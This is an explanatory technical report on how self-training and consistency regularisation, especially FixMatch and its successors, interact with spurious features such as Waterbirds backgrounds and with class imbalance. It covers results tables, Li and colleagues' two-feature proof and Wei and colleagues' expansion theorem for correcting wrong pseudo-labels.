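# Consistency regularisation and self-training: robustness to spurious features and dataset imbalance

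## What spurious features, class imbalance and self-training are

Self-training and consistency regularisation are methods for training a machine-learning model on unlabelled examples. In self-training, a model predicts labels for these examples, and then the same model or a new one trains on the predictions as if they were correct. Consistency regularisation penalises a model for changing its prediction when the input changes in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a photograph shifting a few pixels to the left. Researchers developed both methods to reduce the need for labelling, which can require expensive experts such as doctors, whereas unlabelled photographs and text are cheap to collect. The methods also change how a model is affected by faults in its initial labelled data, such as a misleading feature that happens to accompany the label (a spurious feature) or a shortage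 of examples of some classes (class imbalance).

### Birds on the wrong background

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list. Training on labels alone means adjusting the classifier's parameters until its average loss on the labelled examples is small. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct class, so the loss is large for a confident mistake and close to zero for a confident correct answer.

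Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset on which this goes wrong in a visible way. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards and the like) from landbirds. In the training set of this dataset, Waterbirds, 95% of each class appears on the matching background. In the test set each class appears equally often on both. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the sizes of the four groups:

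| Group | Training photographs | Test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

The background is the spurious feature. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training photographs, or 95%. On the test set, it would be right half the time and would misclassify every waterbird in a forest.

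A spurious feature, in this report, is one that is correlated with the label in the training data but not in the data where the model will be used. In statistics, "spurious" usually just means non-causal, which includes correlations that are safe to use for prediction. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the sky, but a forecaster could still use the correlation because it is stable. A classifier goes wrong when a correlation it relies on stops holding. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, mention networks that learned to recognise pneumonia from the metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of from signs of the disease. A spurious correlation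 is a property of the data, and a model may or may not use it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reserves the word "shortcut" for cases where a model does.

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image network, on the labelled birds until it fitted every training photograph, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its average accuracy on test photographs, with groups weighted by their share of the training set, was 97.3%. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest across the four groups, was 60.0%. The network had memorised the exceptions without learning enough from them to classify new ones reliably. When the researchers stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8% but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what the background-only rule would score. The network seems to have learned the background first and the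 bird later. Ye and colleagues explain why this would happen. The average loss does not distinguish background features from bird features, so minimising it favours the background if the background is easier to learn and nearly as predictive.

One remedy is to replace the average with the loss on the worst group,

$$\max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\,[\ell(f(x),y)],$$

where $g$ runs over the four groups, $P_g$ is the distribution of photographs in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the loss of classifier $f$. With the same single pass through the data, this raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%. The price is that somebody must record the background of every training photograph, and must have suspected the background to begin with. Worst-group accuracy has the same limitation as a measure, since it covers only the groups that somebody defined. When the experiments in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation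 via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species inside Waterbirds' minority group, most of the existing methods lost worst-group accuracy, and one that had a slight edge on the original dataset fell by about 34.7%.

Waterbirds is imbalanced too, with 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds in the training set. A classifier that always answers "landbird" is 77% accurate on this set. Waterbirds contribute less than a quarter of the terms in the average loss, so a classifier that is unsure gets a lower loss by favouring the common class. Class imbalance and spurious features can each cause errors without the other. Both affect the 56 waterbirds on land, about 1% of the training set, which belong to the rare class and have a background typical of landbirds.

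Class proportions can also differ between the source data, on which a model is first trained, and the target data, on which it must then work. They barely differ in the original Waterbirds split, where waterbirds make up 23% of the training set and 22% of the test set. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) uses a preprocessed version of the dataset and treats it as a case where both class proportions and backgrounds change.

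### Training on predictions

Suppose now that someone adds several thousand bird photographs with no labels. Learning one task from a few labelled and many unlabelled examples is semi-supervised learning. (Self-supervised learning, despite the name, is something else: a model learns general features from unlabelled data before anyone gives it a task, for instance by predicting how far an image has been rotated.)

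Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, describe the basic loop. Train a classifier on the labelled photographs. Let it predict the unlabelled ones, keep the predictions it is most confident about, add those photographs to the training set with the predicted labels, and train again. The loop ends when no unlabelled photographs remain or none qualifies. A predicted label used in this way is a pseudo-label, and the model that supplies it is the pseudo-labeller. Write $u_1,\dots,u_N$ for the unlabelled photographs, $\hat y_i$ for the class that the pseudo-labeller thinks most likely for $u_i$, $c_i$ for the probability it gives that class, and $p(y\mid u_i)$ for the prediction of the model in training. The loss on the unlabelled photographs is then

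$$L_{\text{self}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]\,\bigl(-\log p(\hat y_i \mid u_i)\bigr).$$

The bracketed condition counts as 1 when it holds and 0 when it fails, so a photograph enters the sum only if the pseudo-labeller's confidence reaches the threshold $\tau$. Training minimises this sum together with the ordinary loss on the labelled photographs. The selection matters because, as Amini and colleagues point out, pseudo-labelling everything after the first round produces a classifier that performs like the initial one. The threshold is hard to set because a low one admits more wrong labels, while a very high one relies heavily on confidence estimates that a small labelled sample may have biased.

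Entropy minimisation gets to nearly the same place without choosing labels. It adds a penalty for unsure predictions,

$$L_{\text{ent}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{y} p(y\mid u_i)\,\log p(y\mid u_i).$$

With two classes, a photograph with predicted probabilities of 50/50 adds 0.69 to the sum over $y$, and one at 97/3 adds 0.13. The easiest way to lower the penalty is to push each prediction further towards the class that already has the higher probability, which training on a pseudo-label also does. Grandvalet and Bengio's *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* derives self-training as the special case in which the penalty has weight 1.

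Consistency regularisation needs no leading class. Let $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ be two random draws of an augmentation, that is, a random change to the input. The loss is

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl\lVert\, p(\cdot\mid \alpha(u_i)) - p(\cdot\mid \alpha'(u_i)) \,\bigr\rVert^2,$$

the squared distance between the model's two sets of class probabilities. A weak augmentation flips or slightly shifts the photograph; a strong one distorts or masks much of it. The randomness can also come from inside the network, as *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) explains, for example from dropout, which switches off random units during training. A model that answers 60/40 every time satisfies this loss perfectly well, although it would do badly on entropy. What the penalty can achieve depends on what the augmentation changes. Flip a photograph of a gull in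 a forest and the forest is still there, so a classifier that goes by the background passes the test.

### From 1965 to FixMatch

The idea of self-training is about sixty years old. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a signal detector that learned by "using its own output instead of a teacher". He showed that, unlike the taught version, it does not converge to the optimal detector, but that it performs almost as well in any practical case. Fralick (1967) studied the same problem in *Learning to recognize patterns without a teacher*. Co-training followed in 1998 and entropy minimisation in 2004. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, applied self-training to deep networks, recomputing the pseudo-labels at every update; with 100 labelled handwritten digits, the test error fell from 21.89% to 16.15%. Consistency losses date from *Learning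 with Pseudo-Ensembles* (2014), which perturbed the network. According to *Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Deep Visual Learning* (2022), its loss measured the disagreement between the model and its perturbed copies. *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* then used the network's combined predictions from different training epochs and augmentations as the target, on the grounds that these should be more accurate than its latest prediction. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined pseudo-labels and consistency in one algorithm.

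Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, gave an argument for why co-training should work and tested it by finding course home pages among 1,051 university web pages. Each page has two views: the words on it and the words in links that point to it. They trained one simple classifier per view on just 12 labelled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier added to the shared training set the page it rated most likely to be a course page and the three it rated least likely. The one-to-three ratio roughly matched the data, an early precaution against class imbalance, which was large enough that always answering "not a course page" gave an error of only 22%. Averaged over five random splits, the error of the two classifiers combined fell from 11.1% with the 12 labels alone to 5.0% with co-training. The link-based classifier improved much less, from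 12.4% to 11.6%.

If, within each class, the words on a page are independent of the words in the links, the page classifier's mistakes fall on the link texts at random, and a learner that tolerates random label noise can still learn from its labels. Blum and Mitchell took their own theorem as a reason to doubt this independence assumption, because it makes learning from unlabelled pages so easy. Ordinary self-training has no second view. If a bird classifier relies on the background, it will tend to mislabel waterbirds in front of a forest as landbirds, and the next model can learn that pattern.

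### Why should the errors shrink?

A model that learns from its own predictions receives no new labels, so it is not obvious why its errors should shrink rather than grow. Grandvalet and Bengio explain the difficulty in terms of likelihood. An unlabelled bird is known only to be either a waterbird or a landbird. Every classifier gives "one or the other" a probability of 1, whatever its parameters, so the photograph favours no classifier over any other. The added entropy and consistency penalties don't supply the missing information either, because a classifier that answers "landbird" with certainty to every photograph has zero entropy and perfect consistency.

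Unlabelled data can therefore help only through an assumption about how inputs relate to labels. The usual assumption is that classes form separate clusters, so the boundary between them should run where examples are sparse. Grandvalet and Bengio tested this on artificial data. When each cluster was a class, entropy minimisation had an average error of 14.1%, against 14.9% for the same kind of classifier trained on labelled examples alone. They then drew the true boundary through the middle of both clusters. A mixture model, which equates clusters with classes, got steadily worse as they added unlabelled data. Entropy minimisation did no harm, but only because cross-validation, which checks a model on held-out labelled examples, had set the weight of the penalty close to zero. Cross-validation can do this only if the labelled examples show that the assumption fails. A held-out sample of Waterbirds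 training photographs would provide little evidence of this, because 95% of them show the bird on the matching background.

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that the new model is often more accurate than its pseudo-labeller, although it never sees a true label for the unlabelled data. Suppose a classifier that relies on the background is given an unlabelled gull in a bamboo forest. It may well predict "landbird" with probability 0.98, which clears a threshold of 0.95, so the next model trains on a gull with the wrong label. If most other gulls have the right label and the new model treats similar birds alike, it may override the mistake (correction). If it instead learns the rule behind the mistake, it will label the next gull in a forest the same way with more confidence, and the error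 will become harder to remove with each round (entrenchment).

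## FixMatch: how it works and why it beats training on labels alone

Sohn and colleagues developed FixMatch at Google Research. The model predicts a label from a lightly altered copy of an unlabelled photograph and is then trained to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy. The loss takes only a few lines of code. Many later methods build on FixMatch, and researchers have worked out what a network learns from its own predictions in more detail for FixMatch than for any other algorithm.

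### One training step

Each step draws a batch of $B = 64$ labelled photographs and $\mu = 7$ times as many unlabelled ones, 448 in all. The program makes a weakly augmented copy $\alpha(x_b)$ of each labelled photograph $x_b$ and computes the usual cross-entropy against its label $y_b$:

$$\ell_s = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} -\log p(y_b \mid \alpha(x_b)).$$

Weak augmentation here means a horizontal flip half of the time and a shift of up to 12.5% in each direction.

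Each unlabelled photograph $u_b$ yields two copies. The model looks at the weak copy and returns class probabilities $q_b = p(\cdot \mid \alpha(u_b))$. If the largest of them is at least $\tau = 0.95$, the most likely class $\hat y_b$ becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise the photograph drops out of this step. The strong copy $\mathcal{A}(u_b)$ goes through a few random operations, such as rotation, shearing or a change of contrast, and then through Cutout, which blanks out a random square. The loss compares the model's prediction for this distorted copy with the pseudo-label:

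$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\max_y q_b(y) \ge \tau\bigr]\,\bigl(-\log p(\hat y_b \mid \mathcal{A}(u_b))\bigr).$$

One gradient step then updates the network's parameters to reduce $\ell_s + \lambda_u \ell_u$, with $\lambda_u = 1$. As *DoubleMatch* (Wallin, Svensson and colleagues, 2022) explains, the gradient treats the prediction on the weak copy as a constant, so the update moves the prediction for the distorted copy towards the label and not the reverse.

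Suppose the model is given an unlabelled photograph of a dog (the numbers here are made up). On the weak copy it gives "dog" 0.97, "cat" 0.02 and everything else 0.01. Since 0.97 is above the threshold, the pseudo-label is "dog". On the strong copy, where a grey square covers most of the head, the model gives "dog" 0.55 and "cat" 0.35. The loss is $-\log 0.55 = 0.60$, and the update raises the "dog" score for dogs whose heads are hidden. Ordinary pseudo-labelling would have computed the loss on the same copy that produced the label, where it is only $-\log 0.97 = 0.03$. The gradient on the "dog" score has size $1 - 0.55 = 0.45$ on the strong copy but only 0.03 on the weak one, so a confident pseudo-label changes the model very little unless the input is made harder.

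Had the model given "cat" 0.97 on the weak copy, the arithmetic would be the same with the wrong class in it.

The sum runs over only the photographs that pass, but the divisor is always 448. If 45 photographs pass early in training, each with a loss of 0.6, then $\ell_u$ is 0.06. If 440 pass with the same loss, it is 0.59. The unlabelled data therefore have more influence as the model becomes more confident. Earlier algorithms got this effect by raising the weight $\lambda_u$ on a schedule, but Sohn and colleagues found that they could leave it fixed.

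### The 2020 results

The main test was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Sohn and colleagues kept the labels of a few training photographs and hid the rest. They also trained the same network on the labelled photographs alone, with strong augmentation. Average accuracy over five choices of labelled photographs was:

| Training | 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
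|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.47% | 58.08% | 86.36% |
| FixMatch | 88.61% | 94.93% | 95.69% |

Before FixMatch appeared in 2020, the best result with 250 labels was already 93.73% accuracy, so earlier methods had achieved most of the improvement over training on labels alone. FixMatch made a larger advance with 40 labels, where the best competitor reached 80.90% in the same codebase. However, results with 40 labels are unstable, and five random seeds on the same labelled set gave accuracies from 86.68% to 94.54%.

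Sohn and colleagues then trained FixMatch with one label per class and varied how typical the ten labelled photographs were, using a ranking from networks trained on all the labels. With the most typical photographs, median accuracy was 78%. With the outliers, training failed to converge even with the help of the unlabelled photographs, and accuracy stayed at 10%, the same as random guessing.

They also varied the threshold on a single set of 250 labels:

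| Threshold | Unlabelled photographs above it | Wrong pseudo-labels among these | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100.00% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

The first two percentages describe the end of training. Sohn and colleagues conclude that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity. The difference in error between thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99 is too small to mean much, since the choice of labelled photographs alone changes the error by about 0.3 points. CIFAR-10 is also an easy case for a high threshold, because the model's confidence ends up above 0.95 for nearly every photograph. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Sohn and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.7.

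The augmentation matters far more than the threshold. With weak augmentation on both copies, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%. With strong augmentation on both, training diverged early, presumably because predictions on badly distorted photographs make poor labels. Removing either Cutout or the other distortions raised the error from 4.84% to 6.15%. Some settings unrelated to unlabelled data were just as important. When labels were few, a weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) ten times too large or too small could lower accuracy by ten percentage points or more, so comparisons between methods from different codebases are unreliable.

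### Earlier parts and later thresholds

FixMatch is mostly a simplification of an earlier method, UDA. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) introduced UDA, which replaced the mild noise of earlier consistency losses with strong augmentation and ignored photographs on which the model's confidence was below a threshold, set at 0.8 for CIFAR-10. UDA used sharpened probabilities as targets. At the paper's setting, sharpening turns a prediction of 80/20 into 97/3, whereas FixMatch uses a hard label, 100/0. Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of target when a threshold was used, and hard labels have one fewer setting to tune.

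FixMatch's pairing of a weak copy with a strong one comes from *ReMixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019). They had tried adding strong augmentation to an earlier algorithm that averages the model's predictions over several copies, but training did not converge. They thought predictions on heavily distorted copies disagreed too much for the average to be a meaningful target, so they took the target from a weak copy instead. ReMixMatch also rescales the predictions so that the class totals match those in the labelled data (distribution alignment), blends pairs of images and adds a rotation task. FixMatch leaves all of this out, and its error was higher on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With 400 labels, its error was 49.95%, against 44.28% for ReMixMatch. Adding distribution alignment to FixMatch reduced its error to 40.14%.

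Mean Teacher, an older consistency method, takes its targets from a running average of the network's parameters. FixMatch takes its pseudo-labels from the current network and uses a running average only for the final evaluation.

Xie and colleagues also gave an argument for strong augmentation. Imagine a graph in which each image is a node, with an edge between two images if an augmentation can turn one into the other. If augmentations never change the true class, a label can spread along the edges to every image in the same connected component. A component without any labelled image remains undecided. If component $i$ contains a share $P_i$ of the images and there are $m$ random labels, the chance that a new image falls in an undecided component is

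$$\sum_i P_i\,(1-P_i)^m.$$

Stronger augmentations connect more images, so there are fewer components and fewer labels are needed. Under the formula, this benefit ends where augmentations can't connect images. No flip or distortion turns a forest into a lake, so in Waterbirds the waterbirds on land would form at least one component of their own. They make up 1.2% of the training set, and a random sample of 100 labelled images would have a 31% chance of including none of them.

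Most of the successors to FixMatch change the threshold. A fixed value of 0.95 favours easy classes, whose photographs reach it early, over hard ones, whose photographs may never reach it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning*, put the main variants into one notation, which amounts to these rules:

| Method | Which pseudo-labels count |
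|---|---|
| FixMatch | Confidence of at least 0.95 |
| FlexMatch | Confidence of at least 0.95 times a factor between 0 and 1, lower for classes on which the model is less confident |
| FreeMatch | As in FlexMatch, with the model's average confidence on unlabelled data in place of 0.95 |
| SoftMatch | All of them, with full weight above the average confidence and less weight below it |

If the FlexMatch factor for "cat" is 0.6, a cat needs a confidence of only 0.57.

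How much this helps depends on the data. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods, all starting from pre-trained networks. On CIFAR-100 with one label per class, FixMatch had an error of 53.2%, compared with 42.7% for FlexMatch and 38.1% for FreeMatch. On STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes) with 100 labels, FixMatch had the lowest error of the five, at 6.0%. It also came first on the medical dataset TissueMNIST with 100 labels, but both leads are about the size of the variation between runs.

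Jiang and colleagues object to thresholds in general, because the photographs that fall below them tend to lie near the boundary between classes, where a classifier has most to learn. They add a second network that picks out useful rejected photographs and corrects their labels. This lowered the error in all 30 combinations of method and setting, by 1.49 points on average. When they returned the rejected photographs with their original pseudo-labels, the error rose above that of the unmodified methods, so the threshold also keeps out harmful labels, even though it discards useful information.

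Wallin and colleagues tried to use the photographs that FixMatch rejects without labelling them. Their method, DoubleMatch, trains the network so that its internal features, rather than its class probabilities, match between the weakly and strongly augmented copies of every photograph. On CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labels, this reduced the error from 23.18% to 21.69%. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, it increased the average error from 11.39% to 14.02%, although the results varied a lot between label sets.

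Sohn and colleagues trained their networks from random parameters, which is no longer the usual practice. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, started from two large pre-trained image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and tested six datasets on which these models do poorly without further training. With DINOv2 and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes everything else, training on the labels alone averaged 56.0%. FixMatch averaged 47.6%, even though it also used the unlabelled images. With CLIP the gap was smaller, with labels alone averaging 55.7% and FixMatch 53.7%.

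On Resisc45, a set of aerial and satellite images, FixMatch improved DINOv2's accuracy from 63.1% to 66.7% with two labels per class but reduced it from 48.6% to 36.6% with one, a difference that the averages don't show. The pseudo-labels may have been good enough to correct errors with two labels per class but not with one, though Zhang and colleagues did not measure this. A simpler form of self-training did better overall, averaging 61.2% with DINOv2 and LoRA. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several pre-trained models on the labels, combined their predictions for every unlabelled image by voting, and trained a new model once on the results, with no threshold.

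Recent methods still use FixMatch as a component. *SemAlign* (2026) builds on it to train classifiers for unfamiliar kinds of images, and *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) uses it to label a pool of images before deciding which to keep.

### A proof with two features per class

Li and colleagues show what the network learns from the distorted copies that it didn't learn from the labels, which these comparisons don't explain. Their analysis covers a simplified network and simplified data, and uses a model of images that Allen-Zhu and Li had introduced to study ensembles.

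There are $k$ equally common classes. An image is a collection of patches, each a vector. Class $i$ has two features, the unit vectors $v_{i,1}$ and $v_{i,2}$, and either one is enough to recognise the class. For cars, these might be wheels and headlights. All the features are at right angles to one another. Most images are "multi-view", meaning they contain both features of their class, each with a total strength of at least 1. A small share are "single-view" and contain only one at full strength, like a car photographed from the front. Images also contain noise and traces of other classes' features, which in a multi-view image have a strength of at most 0.4.

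The network has $m$ filters $w_{i,1},\dots,w_{i,m}$ for each class, and its score for class $i$ on an image with patches $x_p$ is

$$F_i(X) = \sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{p} \sigma(\langle w_{i,r}, x_p\rangle).$$

The function $\sigma$ is zero for negative inputs, grows like $z^q$ with $q \ge 3$ for small positive ones, and is linear for large ones. To track how much the network has learned of feature $l$, Li and colleagues add up the positive overlaps between the filters and the feature:

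$$\Phi_{i,l} = \sum_{r=1}^{m} \max(0, \langle w_{i,r}, v_{i,l}\rangle).$$

Allen-Zhu and Li had already analysed supervised training. For each class, one of the two values grows to the order of $\log k$ and the other stays close to zero. Which one grows depends on the random starting filters, because training amplifies small differences between them. With $q = 3$, an overlap $z$ at first grows at a rate proportional to $z^2$. Suppose the overlaps with wheels and headlights start at 0.012 and 0.010. If both kept growing at this rate, the headlight overlap would still be below 0.06 when the wheel overlap reached 1. The network then classifies nearly all cars correctly by their wheels, so the loss is almost zero and there is no gradient left for learning headlights. The few labelled cars without visible wheels don't change this, because the network memorises the noise in those images.

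On new images, this network recognises every car with visible wheels and fails on cars that show only headlights. A single-view image is equally likely to show either feature, so the error on these images is about 50%.

FixMatch starts out like training on labels alone. Hardly any prediction clears the confidence threshold, so the network learns mostly from the labelled images and picks up one feature per class. The second phase begins when the network becomes confident enough for its predictions to clear the threshold. Li and colleagues assume that strong augmentation removes one of the two features from a multi-view image with probability $\pi_2$, and never removes both. When it removes one, they assume it removes the first with probability $\pi_1$.

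Suppose $\pi_2 = 0.1$, $\pi_1 = 0.5$, and there are 10,000 unlabelled cars with both features. The wheels are visible in the weak copies, so the pseudo-label "car" is confident and correct. In about 500 of the strong copies, the wheels are gone. The network cannot recognise these cars, so its loss on them is high, while its loss on the other 9,500 is close to zero. The 500 therefore dominate the gradient, and the network can reduce their loss only by learning the headlights. By the end of this phase, both $\Phi_{i,1}$ and $\Phi_{i,2}$ are of order $\log k$ for every class. The network then classifies both single-view and multi-view images correctly, with probability approaching 1 as the number of classes grows.

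In the proof, the same distortions don't help when applied to the labelled images because $\pi_2$ is tiny. A small labelled set therefore yields too few images without the learned feature, and the network can memorise them. The unlabelled set has to be larger by a factor that grows as a power of $k$. An experiment on STL-10 with 40 labels fits this account. Removing Cutout lowered accuracy from 23.98% to 22.88% when training on labels alone, and from 68.30% to 53.64% with FixMatch.

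Other experiments support parts of the model. A network trained with weak augmentation scored 80.95% on CIFAR-100 test images but 38.67% when CutOut masked part of each image, so the mask often hides something the network needs. Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions behind a prediction, picked out the front wheel of a bicycle for a network trained on labels alone and both wheels for one trained with FixMatch. The Grad-CAM results cover only a handful of example images, so they illustrate the proof more than they confirm it.

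Li and colleagues also treat weak augmentation as if it did nothing. Removing it lowered their accuracy by only 0.08 points on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labels and 0.82 points on STL-10 with 1,000. With 250 labels, however, Sohn and colleagues found that the network overfitted its own pseudo-labels without weak augmentation, so the simplification may hold only when labels are fairly plentiful.

The proof doesn't explain the size of the gains in practice. Single-view images are rare by assumption, and supervised training already gets all the others right, so the two methods should have almost the same average accuracy. But on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, they were 53 points apart. The network evidently didn't learn even one reliable feature per class from 40 labels, a situation that the proof excludes. The proof describes a gain on a small subgroup, much like the waterbirds on land, which would barely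 change the average accuracy.

The analysis also leaves out class imbalance, since it treats all classes as equally common. Li and colleagues extend the result to FlexMatch by arguing that equal classes learn at the same speed. This lets them set all the class factors to 1, which removes the difference between FlexMatch and FixMatch.

### Masking what the network already uses

If the benefit comes from copies that lack the learned feature, masking a random square is an inefficient way to produce them. Li and colleagues' variant, Semantic-Aware FixMatch (SA-FixMatch), chooses where to place the mask. When an unlabelled photograph has a confident pseudo-label, Grad-CAM locates the regions that led to the prediction, and the mask covers the one that contributed most. In theory, this multiplies the number of unlabelled images needed by $\max(\pi_1\pi_2, (1-\pi_1)\pi_2)$, which would be one twentieth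 with the values in the car example. Li and colleagues used the targeted mask only for the last 32 of 150 training epochs, once the network had learned some features to mask, and total training time grew by about 15%.

| Dataset and labels | Labels only | FixMatch | SA-FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 11.45% | 55.16% | 55.57% |
| STL-10, 40 | 23.61% | 70.00% | 71.81% |
| Imagewoof, 250 | 25.94% | 43.00% | 46.73% |
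| Imagewoof, 2,000 | 60.77% | 74.05% | 75.62% |
| ImageNet, 100,000 | 44.62% | 50.80% | 52.18% |

The improvement over FixMatch is clearest on Imagewoof (dog breeds) and ImageNet. In those photographs the subject usually fills less than a quarter of the frame, so a random square often misses it. In CIFAR-100 and STL-10 the subject fills most of the frame, so almost any large mask hides part of it. On STL-10 the difference is well within the variation between runs.

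Changing the size of the mask gives a better test of the mechanism. A small mask has to be in the right place, so aiming should matter most when the mask is small. On CIFAR-100, where images are 32 pixels wide, FixMatch and SA-FixMatch were about half a point apart with 400 labels and a mask 16 pixels wide. With a mask of 4 pixels, FixMatch fell to 48.65% and SA-FixMatch only to 52.71%.

Li and colleagues also ran both methods with the labelled images reused as the unlabelled set. On STL-10 with 40 images, accuracy was 19.93% with labels alone, 38.88% with FixMatch and 40.25% with SA-FixMatch. Some of the advantage over supervised training therefore comes from matching predictions on weakly and strongly augmented copies rather than from new data. The proof for SA-FixMatch covers this case, but the proof for ordinary FixMatch does not, because it requires far more unlabelled than labelled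 images.

### If one of the two features is spurious

In the mathematics, a feature is any pattern that correlates with the label. It doesn't have to be part of the object, as wheels and headlights are parts of a car. What follows is an inference from how the proof works, not a result that Li and colleagues report.

Suppose the class "waterbird" has two features, the bird and the water behind it. Consider first a network that has learned the water, as the Waterbirds network in the previous section seems to have done early in training. It gives an unlabelled image of a gull at sea the correct pseudo-label, "waterbird". When a mask covers the sea, the network can only predict that label from the gull, so it has to learn what a gull looks like, and in this case training works against the spurious feature.

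If the network has instead learned to recognise the bird and ignore the background, the pseudo-label is still "waterbird", but the informative copy is now the one in which the mask covers the gull. Only water is visible in that copy, so FixMatch would teach the network to rely on water, a spurious feature it had been ignoring. SA-FixMatch would do so faster because it always masks whatever the network relies on most.

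The proof assumes that an image never contains another class's feature at full strength, which is why a confident pseudo-label can be trusted. A photograph of a gull in a forest violates this assumption because the forest is a full-strength landbird feature in an image of a waterbird. A network that relies on the background therefore labels the photograph "landbird". If the mask then covers the trees, the update trains the network to classify gulls as landbirds, which damages the feature that could have corrected the error.

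The mix of backgrounds in the unlabelled photographs also matters. If 95% of the waterbirds are on water, "waterbird" is a good guess from the water alone. If backgrounds are evenly mixed and the pseudo-labels are based on the birds, the background does not help predict the labels, so training does not encourage the network to use it. An even mix does not help if the pseudo-labels are based on the background, because they then match the background in every photograph.

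## How similar examples correct wrong pseudo-labels: the expansion theorem

Li and colleagues' proof for FixMatch assumes that confident pseudo-labels are correct. In practice some are wrong, and a model that fitted them perfectly would reproduce every mistake. Wei and colleagues proved that if images with wrong pseudo-labels have enough similar images with correct ones, a new model, or student, that fits the pseudo-labels and also keeps its predictions consistent makes fewer errors than the pseudo-labeller.

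### Neighbours, expansion and separation

The theorem needs a definition of "similar". Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a set of augmentations and $r$ a small distance. The transformation set of an image $x$ contains every image that lies within $r$ of an augmented copy of $x$:

$$\mathcal{B}(x) = \{x' : \lVert x' - T(x)\rVert \le r \text{ for some } T \in \mathcal{T}\}.$$

Two images are neighbours if their transformation sets overlap, meaning that some third image is a small change away from both. The neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}(V)$ of a set of images $V$ contains the images in $V$ and all their neighbours.

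Now let $P_i$ be the distribution of images within class $i$. It satisfies $(a,c)$-expansion if every set $V$ with $P_i(V) \le a$ has

$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\, 1\}.$$

With $a = 0.16$ and $c = 6$, any set that makes up 2% of a class must have a neighbourhood that covers at least 12% of the class. Expansion therefore rules out small groups of images that have no neighbours elsewhere in their class. The neighbourhood of such a group is no larger than the group itself, so the condition fails for any $c$ above 1.

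The second assumption, separation, is that neighbours rarely belong to different classes. It requires a small $\mu$, the share of images whose true class changes under at least one allowed transformation. Stronger augmentations enlarge the neighbourhoods and so increase $c$, but they can also increase $\mu$, for example by turning a handwritten 6 upside down, which makes it a 9.

Both assumptions concern the whole distribution of possible images, because the images in a training set are usually too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with classes that are Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions. With $r = 1/(2\sqrt{d})$, the distribution satisfies $(0.5, 1.5)$-expansion, and tripling $r$ gives $(0.16, 6)$-expansion. Yet when $d$ is large, any two sampled points are much further apart than $r$, so a nearest-neighbour method would find no neighbours within that distance.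 A neural network can still benefit because it learns a function that also covers the images between the samples. Wei and colleagues give separate bounds on how many unlabelled examples it needs.

### Why overruling a wrong label is cheaper than spreading it

Let $G_{\text{pl}}$ be the pseudo-labeller and $G$ the student. Write $D(G)$ for the share of images on which the two disagree, $R(G)$ for the share on which some allowed transformation changes the student's answer, and $\text{Err}$ for the share of wrong answers. The student minimises

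$$\frac{c+1}{c-1}\,D(G) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,R(G) - \text{Err}(G_{\text{pl}}).$$

The last term is constant, so only the balance between fitting the pseudo-labels and staying consistent matters. FixMatch's loss balances similar goals, but $R(G)$ is stricter because an image counts as a failure if even one transformation changes the prediction.

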